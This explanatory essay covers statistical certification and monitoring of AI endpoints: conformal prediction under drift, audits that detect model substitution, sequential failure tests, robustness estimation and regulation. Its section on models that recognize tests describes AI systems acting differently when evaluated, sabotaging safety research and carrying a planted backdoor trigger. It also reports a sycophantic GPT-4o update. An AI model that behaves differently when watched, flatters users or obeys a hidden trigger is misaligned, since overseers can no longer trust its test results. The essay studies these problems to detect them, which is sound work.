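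Statisticians call it a covariate shift when the mix of requests changes but the right answer to each request stays the same, and a concept shift when the right answers change. If the company moves refund disputes from billing to a new legal queue, customers write the same tickets and the endpoint gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong.

A real change often combines covariate shift and concept shift, but the company has to detect them differently. It can detect a covariate shift from unlabelled tickets, for example by counting how many mention the new product. A concept shift does not change the tickets, so the company can find it only by checking answers against up-to-date labels.

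### Reweighting old tickets

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, in work that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, summarize. Their method gives each calibration ticket x a weight, called a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (probability of x in the new traffic) / (probability of x in the old traffic)

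Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 calibration tickets, or 2%, came from a trial of the new product, which now supplies 20% of traffic. Each of those 20 tickets gets a weight of 20%/2% = 10, and each of the others gets 80%/98% ≈ 0.82. The method sorts the scores, adds up the weights from the lowest score upwards, and sets the threshold at the score where the running sum reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new ticket, whose unknown score the method treats as infinitely high.

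The 20 trial tickets now carry a fifth of the calibration weight, matching the product's share of traffic. If the tickets about each product are otherwise like the earlier ones, coverage meets its target again. But the result depends heavily on whether those 20 tickets were typical. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted tickets are equivalent to about 377 unweighted ones. If the company had run no trial, the old traffic would contain no tickets about the product, the ratio would be infinite, and the company would have to label some new tickets.

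The ratios were easy to calculate because the example assumes that only the product matters. In practice, the company would need a ratio for the full text of each ticket, which it could only estimate. Barber and colleagues note that the ratio has to be known or closely approximated for the coverage to be right. No ratio can correct for a concept shift, because the old tickets then carry the wrong labels.

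### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require knowing the shift. The company chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration ticket without looking at the data, usually giving more weight to recent tickets. Coverage may then fall short of the target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the sequence's probability distribution would change if ticket i and the new ticket traded places. It is measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the tickets are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the guarantee does not weaken, whatever the weights. For independent tickets, dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ², where δ is the distance between ticket i's distribution and the current one.

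If there was no trial, δ is 0.2 for tickets from before the launch, because a fifth of current traffic is of a kind that did not exist then. So dᵢ is at most 0.36. With 1,000 labelled tickets from before the launch, 200 from after it and equal weights, the maximum loss is 1,000 × 0.36/1,201, or 30 percentage points, so a 95% target would guarantee only 65%.

The company could instead give the latest ticket a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. The tickets from before the launch then have only 13% of the total weight, the maximum loss falls to 4.8 points, and the 95% target guarantees 90.2%. However, the weighting also reduces the effective sample to about 200 tickets. The company could not use a 99% target, because the new ticket alone has 1% of the weight, which would make the threshold infinite.

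These figures are worst cases, and they are loose in this example. With only the 1,000 old tickets and equal weights, the formula allows a loss of 36 points. But four fifths of the traffic hasn't changed, so even if every set for the new product missed the correct answer, coverage would fall from 95% to 76%, a loss of 19 points. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which compares only the scores. If customers start adding emoji that don't affect the model's answers, the scores stay the same, and the tighter bound shows no loss.

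The company cannot know δ for a change it hasn't noticed, so the bound is more useful as a reason to favour recent data than as a number to put in a certificate. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw the same lesson. On records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

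### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Another method makes no assumption about the shift at all. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). In a common variant, the company moves the threshold q after each ticket:

new q = old q + η × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the prediction set missed the right queue and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable miss rate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so one miss balances nine successes.

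If scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of misses among T tickets can differ from αT by at most (1 + η)/η, which is 21 here. After 10,000 tickets, the company will have had between 979 and 1,021 misses, whatever its customers wrote. The bound holds because the threshold stays within a limited range. Once it passes 1, every set contains every queue, so there are no misses and the threshold falls. Once it drops below 0, every set is empty, so every ticket is a miss and the threshold rises. The threshold's net change is η times the difference between the number of misses and αT, so that difference has to stay small too.

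This guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the next ticket. On the day of the launch, the sets may miss much more than 10% of the time until the threshold adjusts. As with marginal coverage, the average can also be on target even when the sets usually miss for a particular group.

Guaranteeing average coverage has a drawback even when the data are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that the threshold moves after every observation, so the chance of coverage keeps fluctuating. If a method had exactly a 10% chance of missing each ticket, its number of misses over 10,000 tickets would have a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method's count never differs from the expected 1,000 by more than 21. It keeps the count steadier than chance would by making sets too large after misses and too small after runs of successes.

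Gui and colleagues prove that every method incurs such a loss if it must bring the average to its target faster than 1/√T, but a looser requirement avoids it. They describe a method that runs ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range. A company that doesn't know whether its traffic will drift would do better with this method than with fixed steps, since it loses little if the traffic is stable.

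Either way, someone has to supply the right answer after each prediction. Staff who pick a queue from a list supply it as they work. An endpoint that sorts tickets unattended produces no such labels, so the company would have to check a random sample of tickets and use the results to adjust the threshold.

### Coverage measured on drifting data

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured what happens to ordinary conformal coverage when nobody recalibrates. They collected 30,066 messages about war that eleven Telegram channels posted between January and June 2026, and trained classifiers to predict which messages people would forward most. They also used 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, where the similar task was to predict which would get the most engagement. The target coverage was 90%.

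| Data | Model | Early coverage | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Linear classifier | 93% (January) | 82% (May) |
| Telegram | Five types of classifier, including the linear one | 92–95% (January) | 80–83% (May) |
| Telegram | Classifiers using text representations from three language models | 92–93% (January) | 85–86% (May) |
| Telegram | Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model trained further for the task | 88.6% (first month) | 81.1% (five months later) |
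| Reddit | Linear classifier | 94% (2019) | 85% (2023) |

The linear classifier's misses on Telegram rose from 7% to 18% in four months, and its share of confident wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%. More capable models did not prevent the decline in performance, although the language-model representations slowed it.

The speed of this decline probably doesn't carry over to support tickets. What people forward during a war depends on the news, while a complaint about a double charge belongs in the same queue in May as in January. Shakhovska and colleagues found large differences between tasks when they tested classifiers on eight standard text datasets, using texts increasingly unlike the training texts. Coverage fell by 45 points on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, and by 9 on SST-2, a set of film reviews. It held steady on datasets where the texts differed little. The ticket company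 would therefore have to measure its own rate of decline.

### Endpoints that change behind the same address

The endpoint can also change while the tickets stay the same. An outsider can look for such changes by comparing two samples of answers, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did for commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to a reference copy of the published model, and calculated

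distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

For the ticket sorter, two answers could count as similar only if they name the same queue. Suppose the reference sends a ticket to billing 70% of the time and to refunds otherwise, while the endpoint sends it to billing only 40% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.58, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.46. The distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the two systems had the same probabilities. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character. They compare the measured distance with the distances that arise by chance between two samples from the reference.

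In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed the test. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could alter the answers. But an endpoint can fail the test without being worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

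Those endpoints are no longer current, but the ticket company can still use the method. It needs no labels, each of the 2024 audits cost less than a dollar, and the reference can be the endpoint's own earlier answers. The company could save 25 tickets, run each one ten times on the day it certifies the endpoint, and repeat the runs every week.

Providers also change endpoints by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Another fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The third could exclude the most probable token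 from selection.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Even if the ticket endpoint had failed on every misrouted request, the initial misrouted share of 0.8% would have raised its failure rate only from 6% to about 6.8%, an increase that a sample of 1,000 tickets cannot reliably detect.

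The average also hid how unevenly users were affected. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A customer could therefore have received degraded answers for days while the provider's overall figures looked almost normal. Customers who periodically tested the model through their own connection would have been more likely to catch this than those who relied on the provider's results. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

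Intentional updates can also make a model worse. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

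None of the evaluations OpenAI used for launches measured sycophancy, so more test questions of the same kind would not have helped. User approval was a poor substitute for a label, since people may like an answer because it flatters them. The product name was also little help in identifying the configuration, because OpenAI had by then made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

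### Audits in 2026

Some services that resell access to commercial models may not deliver the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three of these "shadow APIs". One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed significantly from the official models' answers to mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

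A provider could also send a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because no single answer would reveal it, and honest providers serve the same model in different configurations. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore measures how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model at several temperatures. It counts the answers that are unusual at every temperature tested and compares that count with those from legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

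*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) detects complete model substitutions at high rates with 250 requests, but finds that changed settings can set off the alarm even when the model is the same. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts, the standing instructions a provider adds to each request, can similarly cause text-based tests to flag honest providers. *AgentProv* avoids this by comparing which tools a model calls, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect them.

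These audits test whether a provider is serving the advertised model, so an alarm caused by a new system prompt is a false alarm. The same alarm is useful to the ticket company, because a new system prompt also changes the configuration. The company should therefore prefer a sensitive test and, when it raises an alarm, label a fresh sample of tickets to see whether the change affects the failure rate.

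### Variation at temperature zero

An endpoint can give different answers to the same ticket even if nobody has changed anything, and even at temperature zero, where the system picks the most probable token at every step. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually run in much less precise number formats, with larger rounding errors.

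A server may add up the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference in rounding can decide which one ranks first, and every later token may then differ. This likely explains the effect of batch size on the small Qwen model.

Some variation at temperature zero comes from real faults. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at this setting. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, which was behind the third fault that summer. The bug appeared only under some conditions, which depended on the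 batch size and whether debugging tools were switched on.

The binomial bound still holds when answers show ordinary variation, because each ticket can have its own probability of failure. But answers must vary in the test as they will in service. If the company runs its test tickets at night on a quiet server, the batches will be smaller than during the day and the results may not carry over exactly, so testing at normal hours is safer. Repeated runs on the day of certification show how much variation is normal, so that the company doesn't mistake a single changed answer a month later for a sign of a new model.

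### Models that recognize a test

The guarantees also depend on the system treating test requests like any others. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its test results and live results are no longer exchangeable, even if the test and live requests are of the same kind.

An agent that issues refunds might break the refund rules in 1% of the cases it identifies as tests and 5% of all others. If it identifies 80% of tests, the tester measures a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, while customers experience 5%. A larger test would only make the tester more confident in the 1.8%.

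In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and studied whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

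Anthropic examined transcripts of its own audits with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticizes the company for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results. In the refund example, the tester could recover the true rate only by knowing both how often the agent recognizes a test and how it behaves when it does.

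Sampling live traffic avoids most of the problem, especially if the company chooses which answers to check after the endpoint has given them, so that the choice cannot affect the answers. Replaying old tickets is weaker, because the dates are stale and any tools the agent calls may be simulations. Before launch, the company can let the endpoint answer real tickets while staff still do the actual sorting. This works well for a ticket sorter but less well for the refund agent, which might detect that its refunds never go through.

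A live sample still cannot reveal behaviour whose trigger it does not contain. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can give identical results on all the certification data yet behave differently when a feature absent from those data later appears. In their demonstration, one model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. They also planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B during training. Coverage on ordinary messages stayed at 88–90%, but when the phrase was present, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without the trigger.

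The paper concludes that certification against such failures needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial endpoint don't have. It acknowledges that its proof shows only that these models can exist, not that they are common. The risk is modest for the ticket sorter, because it can only name a queue and because sampled tickets look like all the others. An agent with access to payments could do much more harm if an attacker exploited it or if its model was badly trained.

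### Watching the failure rate continuously

The company cannot rule out these changes, so it has to watch for them. It could label some new tickets every week and test whether the failure rate has passed a tolerated level, say 8%, but repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is exactly 8% and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

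A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5%, however often anyone looks. One way to build it is as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 8%. The company starts with an imaginary balance of 1. After each labelled ticket, it multiplies the balance by one of two factors:

- 12.8%/8% = 1.6 if the endpoint failed
- 87.2%/92% = 0.948 if the endpoint was right

The 12.8% is the failure rate the company wants to detect quickly. If the true rate is 8%, the average factor is 0.08 × 1.6 + 0.92 × 0.948, which comes to 1, so the bets are fair. At lower failure rates, the bets lose money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. The company can therefore check the balance after every ticket and sound the alarm if it reaches 20.

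If monitoring starts on the day the failure rate rises to 12.8%, the alarm goes off after about 235 labelled tickets on average. With staff labelling 50 randomly chosen tickets a day, that takes almost five days. During that time, the endpoint missorts over 300 more tickets than it would have at the earlier failure rate.

The delay is much longer if the test has already been running. While the failure rate was 6%, the balance was shrinking, and after 500 labelled tickets it would typically be about 0.000015. Recovering would take more than 800 extra tickets. The company can prevent this by resetting the balance to 1 whenever it falls lower, but with an alarm level of 20, such frequent resets would cause false alarms. Raising the alarm level to 10,000 keeps the average gap between false alarms at 10,000 labelled tickets or more. The alarm then sounds roughly 600 labelled tickets, or twelve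 days, after the change.

Testing groups separately can shorten the delay. If the company runs a test only on tickets about the new product, and bets on a failure rate of 40%, it needs only about nine labelled tickets on average to reach a balance of 20. But the company has to think of testing that group, and it has to split the 5% risk among all the groups it tests.

The bets require each labelled ticket to have at most an 8% chance of failure given everything before it, but the tickets need not be independent. An outage can break this condition, because once the endpoint has missorted one of 200 nearly identical tickets, it will probably missort the next one too. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive results undermines simple uses of exchangeability. Drawing the 50 tickets at random from the whole day makes such clusters less likely to dominate the sample.

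Other sequential tests check for any departure from exchangeability. Barber and colleagues mention versions built on conformal prediction. Under exchangeability, a new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the company can test for a departure by betting that high ranks will come up too often. Such a test may detect changes sooner, but it can also flag harmless ones. A direct test of the failure rate doesn't flag a change as long as the endpoint keeps sorting well enough.

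Monitors that use only unlabelled requests don't have to wait for labels. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that measures how far incoming text has moved from the training data. On the Reddit posts, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with later errors, up to six years ahead, and having the model decline to answer when the monitor gave a warning cut errors by 28%. The ticket company could use a similar monitor to detect the new product on its first day. The monitor would not detect that refund disputes had moved to the legal queue, because the tickets would look the same.

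No monitor of this kind would catch deleted tickets fast enough. If an update made the endpoint delete one ticket in 1,000, staff labeling 50 random tickets a day would take 20 days on average to find the first deletion. By then the endpoint would have deleted about 20 tickets, at a cost of $10,000. It would be cheaper to hold every ticket marked as spam for a few days and have a person check them before they are deleted.

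## The case for certifying reliability, and the objections

The ticket company now has a random sample of its own tickets, a limit on the failure rate, a record of the configuration and several ways to notice changes. A certificate combines these into one statement: a named configuration meets a stated threshold, under stated conditions, at a stated confidence, for a stated period. The argument for requiring certificates runs as follows:

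1. Anyone who puts a model into service relies on a claim about how often it will fail in future, under particular conditions.
2. A test score is not such a claim, because it only describes past results on chosen questions.
3. A certificate is such a claim. It fixes what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable rate, the requests covered, the confidence level, the configuration, the expiry date and the party responsible.
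4. High-stakes deployments should therefore require a certificate.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is plenty of evidence for the second. *Bounding the Black Box*, for example, cites a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in wording or format make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A safety score from one fixed set of prompts would not show this variation.

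But the conclusion also requires that the failure rate that matters can be certified and that the certificate is worth its cost. Both premises are plausible for missorted tickets. For a brake that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, certification may be impossible, and requiring a certificate would then amount to a ban.

### A certificate for the ticket endpoint

Suppose that before drawing its 1,000 tickets, the company decided to accept a failure rate of at most 8% overall and at most 12% for tickets in Spanish. Of the 60 missorted tickets, six were among the 100 in Spanish. The certificate could look like this:

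| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, prompt, settings, tools and serving software on the test date, as far as the provider discloses them |
| Failure | The endpoint puts a ticket in a queue that staff consider wrong |
| Requests covered | English and Spanish tickets from existing customers about current products, with the current eight queues |
| Thresholds | 8% of all tickets, 12% of Spanish tickets |
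| Evidence | 1,000 tickets drawn at random from live traffic, with 60 failures; 100 of them in Spanish, with 6 failures |
| Result | Failure rate at most 7.4% overall and 11.5% in Spanish, each at 95% confidence |
| Assumption | Tickets in the next three months will resemble those in the sample |
| Not covered | Deletions. A person checks every ticket marked as spam before anyone deletes it |
| Expiry | Three months after the test, or earlier if the configuration or the tickets change |
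| Responsible party | The head of customer support, who can take the endpoint out of service |

The endpoint passes both thresholds, but the expiry date depends on a guess about how fast performance declines. If the failure rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points a month, the limit of 7.4% will take at least three months to reach 8%.

All the evidence in this table comes from a test, so one could object that the certificate is only a test result with more paperwork. Readers would learn nearly as much if the company published the result with its sampling method, confidence bound and configuration. The certificate adds a pass mark chosen in advance, an expiry date, and a person who has to act if something goes wrong. These additions require little work, since labelling at 30 seconds per ticket takes a little over eight hours every three months.

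The company chose the 8% limit, rather than deriving it from statistics, because customers wait longer when a ticket is misplaced. Those customers had no say in the choice. On cost alone, the company could accept a much higher failure rate, since sorting all 1,000 daily tickets by hand at $1 each would cost $1,000 a day, while 80 misplaced tickets cost $80. An overall threshold alone would also allow most Spanish tickets to be misplaced. The separate 12% limit for Spanish rules this out, although it is still a weaker guarantee than 8%.

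### Who sets the threshold

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem accept that thresholds are political and design their scheme accordingly. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation the system must handle, ε. In the second, the developer uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ, and the developer must repeat the test after any material update or change of use.

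Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. A society that sets one accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel, and engineering calculations can't determine how many are acceptable. They want regulators to hold public deliberations on these numbers, and say no major jurisdiction has done so yet.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are political, because a developer who releases a system without a threshold has still accepted some failure rate. Publishing the number lets other people dispute it but does not make it fair, since an industry can lobby for a lax δ as easily as for a lax law. The authority may also have little data for setting the threshold. Aviation had decades of accident records, but Levy and Perl point out that nobody has such a record for AI in acute medical triage or emergency response.

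### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a failure rate

The statistical tools in the second stage are older than the scheme. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wanted to know how often random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, would make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Such failures can be too rare to count in a reasonable number of trials, so RoMA estimates their frequency from near misses:

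1. Take an image and make, for example, 1,000 copies with small random changes, none larger than ε.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong label.
3. Use a standard statistical test, Anderson–Darling, to check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a formula called the Box–Cox transformation and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
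4. From the fitted curve, calculate the chance that a new copy would produce a wrong label with confidence above a chosen limit.

In one example, the wrong-label confidences averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 96% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the image's robustness score was about 96%.

RoMA scores one image at a time. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) average the scores over a sample of images from one category and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average. They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 small images from each of ten categories. Aeroplanes had the highest score, 99.91%, and cats and ships the lowest, 99.52%.

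A buyer could easily overestimate what these scores mean. gRoMA evaluates only images that the network classifies correctly, so the 6.3% of test images that this network got wrong do not lower its robustness scores. The scores also have an error tolerance of five percentage points, so the true score for ships could be as low as 94.5%.

Even that tolerance depends on an assumption about how widely individual scores can vary, which Hoeffding's inequality requires. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz used five standard deviations on either side of the average, which they justified by assuming normality. If they had allowed any score between 0 and 1, the inequality would have given an upper bound of 61% on the chance that an average over 100 images was at least five points too high.

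The assumption of normality is also RoMA's own weak point. In the 2021 experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images had normally distributed confidences before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The average excludes the remaining images, which may be the ones on which the network behaves most strangely.

Passing the normality test does not show that the estimate is right either, because the test examines only the sampled confidences. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average. The largest of 1,000 values usually lies a little over three above it, so an estimate of one in a billion depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. Suppose one scratch in 10,000 makes the network miss a pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 scratches has a 90% chance of containing no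 such scratch, and the other confidences could still fit a normal distribution perfectly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA could certify an unsafe system in this way.

They suggest that if the confidences are not normally distributed, the tester should narrow the range of inputs until they are, or check every possible input. For a language model, narrowing might mean testing with synonyms instead of typing errors. But customers will still make typing errors, which the narrower test would not cover.

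The two-stage scheme does not depend on RoMA. RoMA needs the model's confidence in each label, so the ticket company could not use it if its endpoint returned only the name of a queue. The exact binomial bound needs only a count of right and wrong answers. An authority could set δ at 8%, and the company's results on its 1,000 tickets would meet it. The bound needs far more data for very low failure rates, but it does not rely on an assumed distribution of confidences.

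### The emergency braking example

*Bounding the Black Box* illustrates the scheme with a car's automatic emergency braking system. It sets δ at one failure per billion operating hours and divides this budget among three conditions: glare, a damaged lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The rule is

Σ (how often condition i occurs) × (probability of failure in condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

The example gives no figures for how often the conditions occur. Suppose there is glare 5% of the time, lens damage 1% of the time and noise all the time. Failure probabilities of 4, 30 and 0.5 in a billion would use up the budget exactly, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.01 × 30 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. Engineers can use the division to see which condition needs work and retrain the network on it.

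Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work. They report no sample size or measured failure rate. They note that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. At 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if none fails.

The example also leaves open how to compare a limit per hour with a failure probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and whether one wrong image counts as a failure depends on how the rest of the braking system uses it. The calculation excludes pedestrians whom the network misses in clear images, because the test begins with images that the network classifies correctly.

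### Comparison with exact methods

RoMA's accuracy is easiest to judge on networks small enough for robustness to be calculated exactly. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's robustness scores were within one percentage point of the exact ones.

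RoMA overstated robustness on four of the six. In one case it estimated a failure rate of 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%. An error of one percentage point may not matter there, but it is ten million times as large as a target of one in a billion. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. RoMA took at most about 15 minutes on each, but its accuracy on them is unknown because there is no exact answer to compare with.

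The same study used typing errors to test a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. The confidences failed the normality test, but the robustness score was 94.44% on 500 sentences, close to the 94.61% on all 1,821. When failures are as common as one in twenty, simply counting them works well enough.

### Why proofs do not yet scale

Exact Count is a kind of formal verification, which aims to prove a property for every input in a defined set. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that no change smaller than ε alters the label of a particular image. The usual approach is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

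Ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a verifier that uses only these ranges will bound the sum between −4 and 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Over many layers the excess grows until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

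Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, and split hard cases into easier ones. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the network. For networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple kind of artificial neuron, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Memory also limits verification. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and the verifier needs more for its own calculations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory by dividing the work between two processors, but the calculated ranges became much looser for deeper networks. A second arrangement reduced peak memory by 34–39% and gave the same ranges as one processor.

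Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the 2026 competition. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks concerned changes to a single pixel. Language models use a design called the transformer and can have billions of parameters. The competition's transformer benchmark contained two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

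In one benchmark, a language model turns each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the lists. The verifier tries to prove that this small network gives the right label for every point in a box drawn around the rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model, and a customer's own rewording may fall outside the box.

Testing a model on every possible text is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs that a short set of rules can describe. Customer complaints can't be described this way, so proof is more useful for the ordinary code around the model.

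### What aviation actually does

In aviation, one in a billion is a target failure rate for a function of the whole aircraft, such as flight control. Engineers assess how serious losing each function would be, set a limit on how often that may happen, and design backups so that one broken part does not cause a disaster. Levy and Katz give the example of jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system.

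DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to carry out more checks the worse the effects of a fault could be. They trace each requirement through the code to the tests, review the code and measure how much of it the tests exercise. They do not have to demonstrate a failure rate. Nobody asks for a measured rate of one in a billion because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, no feasible test could establish it.

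Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. A careful process can ensure that software meets its requirements, but those requirements can be dangerous.

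The process also does not transfer easily to machine learning. A reviewer can check which requirement a line of code serves, but no one can do this for a single weight in a neural network. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for *Bounding the Black Box* than it first appears. It shows that regulators can set numerical targets for whole systems, but it offers no example of software that passed a test at the one-in-a-billion level.

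The jet engine is the better model for AI, because its failure rate is high enough to measure and the rest of the aircraft compensates for failures. The ticket company can likewise rely on a person who checks the spam queue to catch the model's errors. None of its 1,000 sampled tickets was wrongly marked as spam, so the upper limit on the rate of such errors is 0.3%. If the checker overlooks at most 2% of these errors, wrong deletions affect at most 0.006% of tickets and cost at most 3 cents per ticket, well below the 10 cents the company was willing to accept. The 2% must be measured accurately, since a checker who rarely sees an error may stop looking.

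Aviation's own standards for machine learning are still in development. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up working groups to write guidelines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for systems with low levels of automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains.

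### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to certify. Its strictest product rules apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and sorting emergency calls but not sorting ordinary support tickets. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before selling them.

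The Act does not set a maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl note that its articles on risk management and accuracy do not specify the form of evidence required, and they cite legal scholars who complain that providers largely assess themselves. A provider could therefore comply with a confidence bound from a random sample, or perhaps with much weaker evidence.

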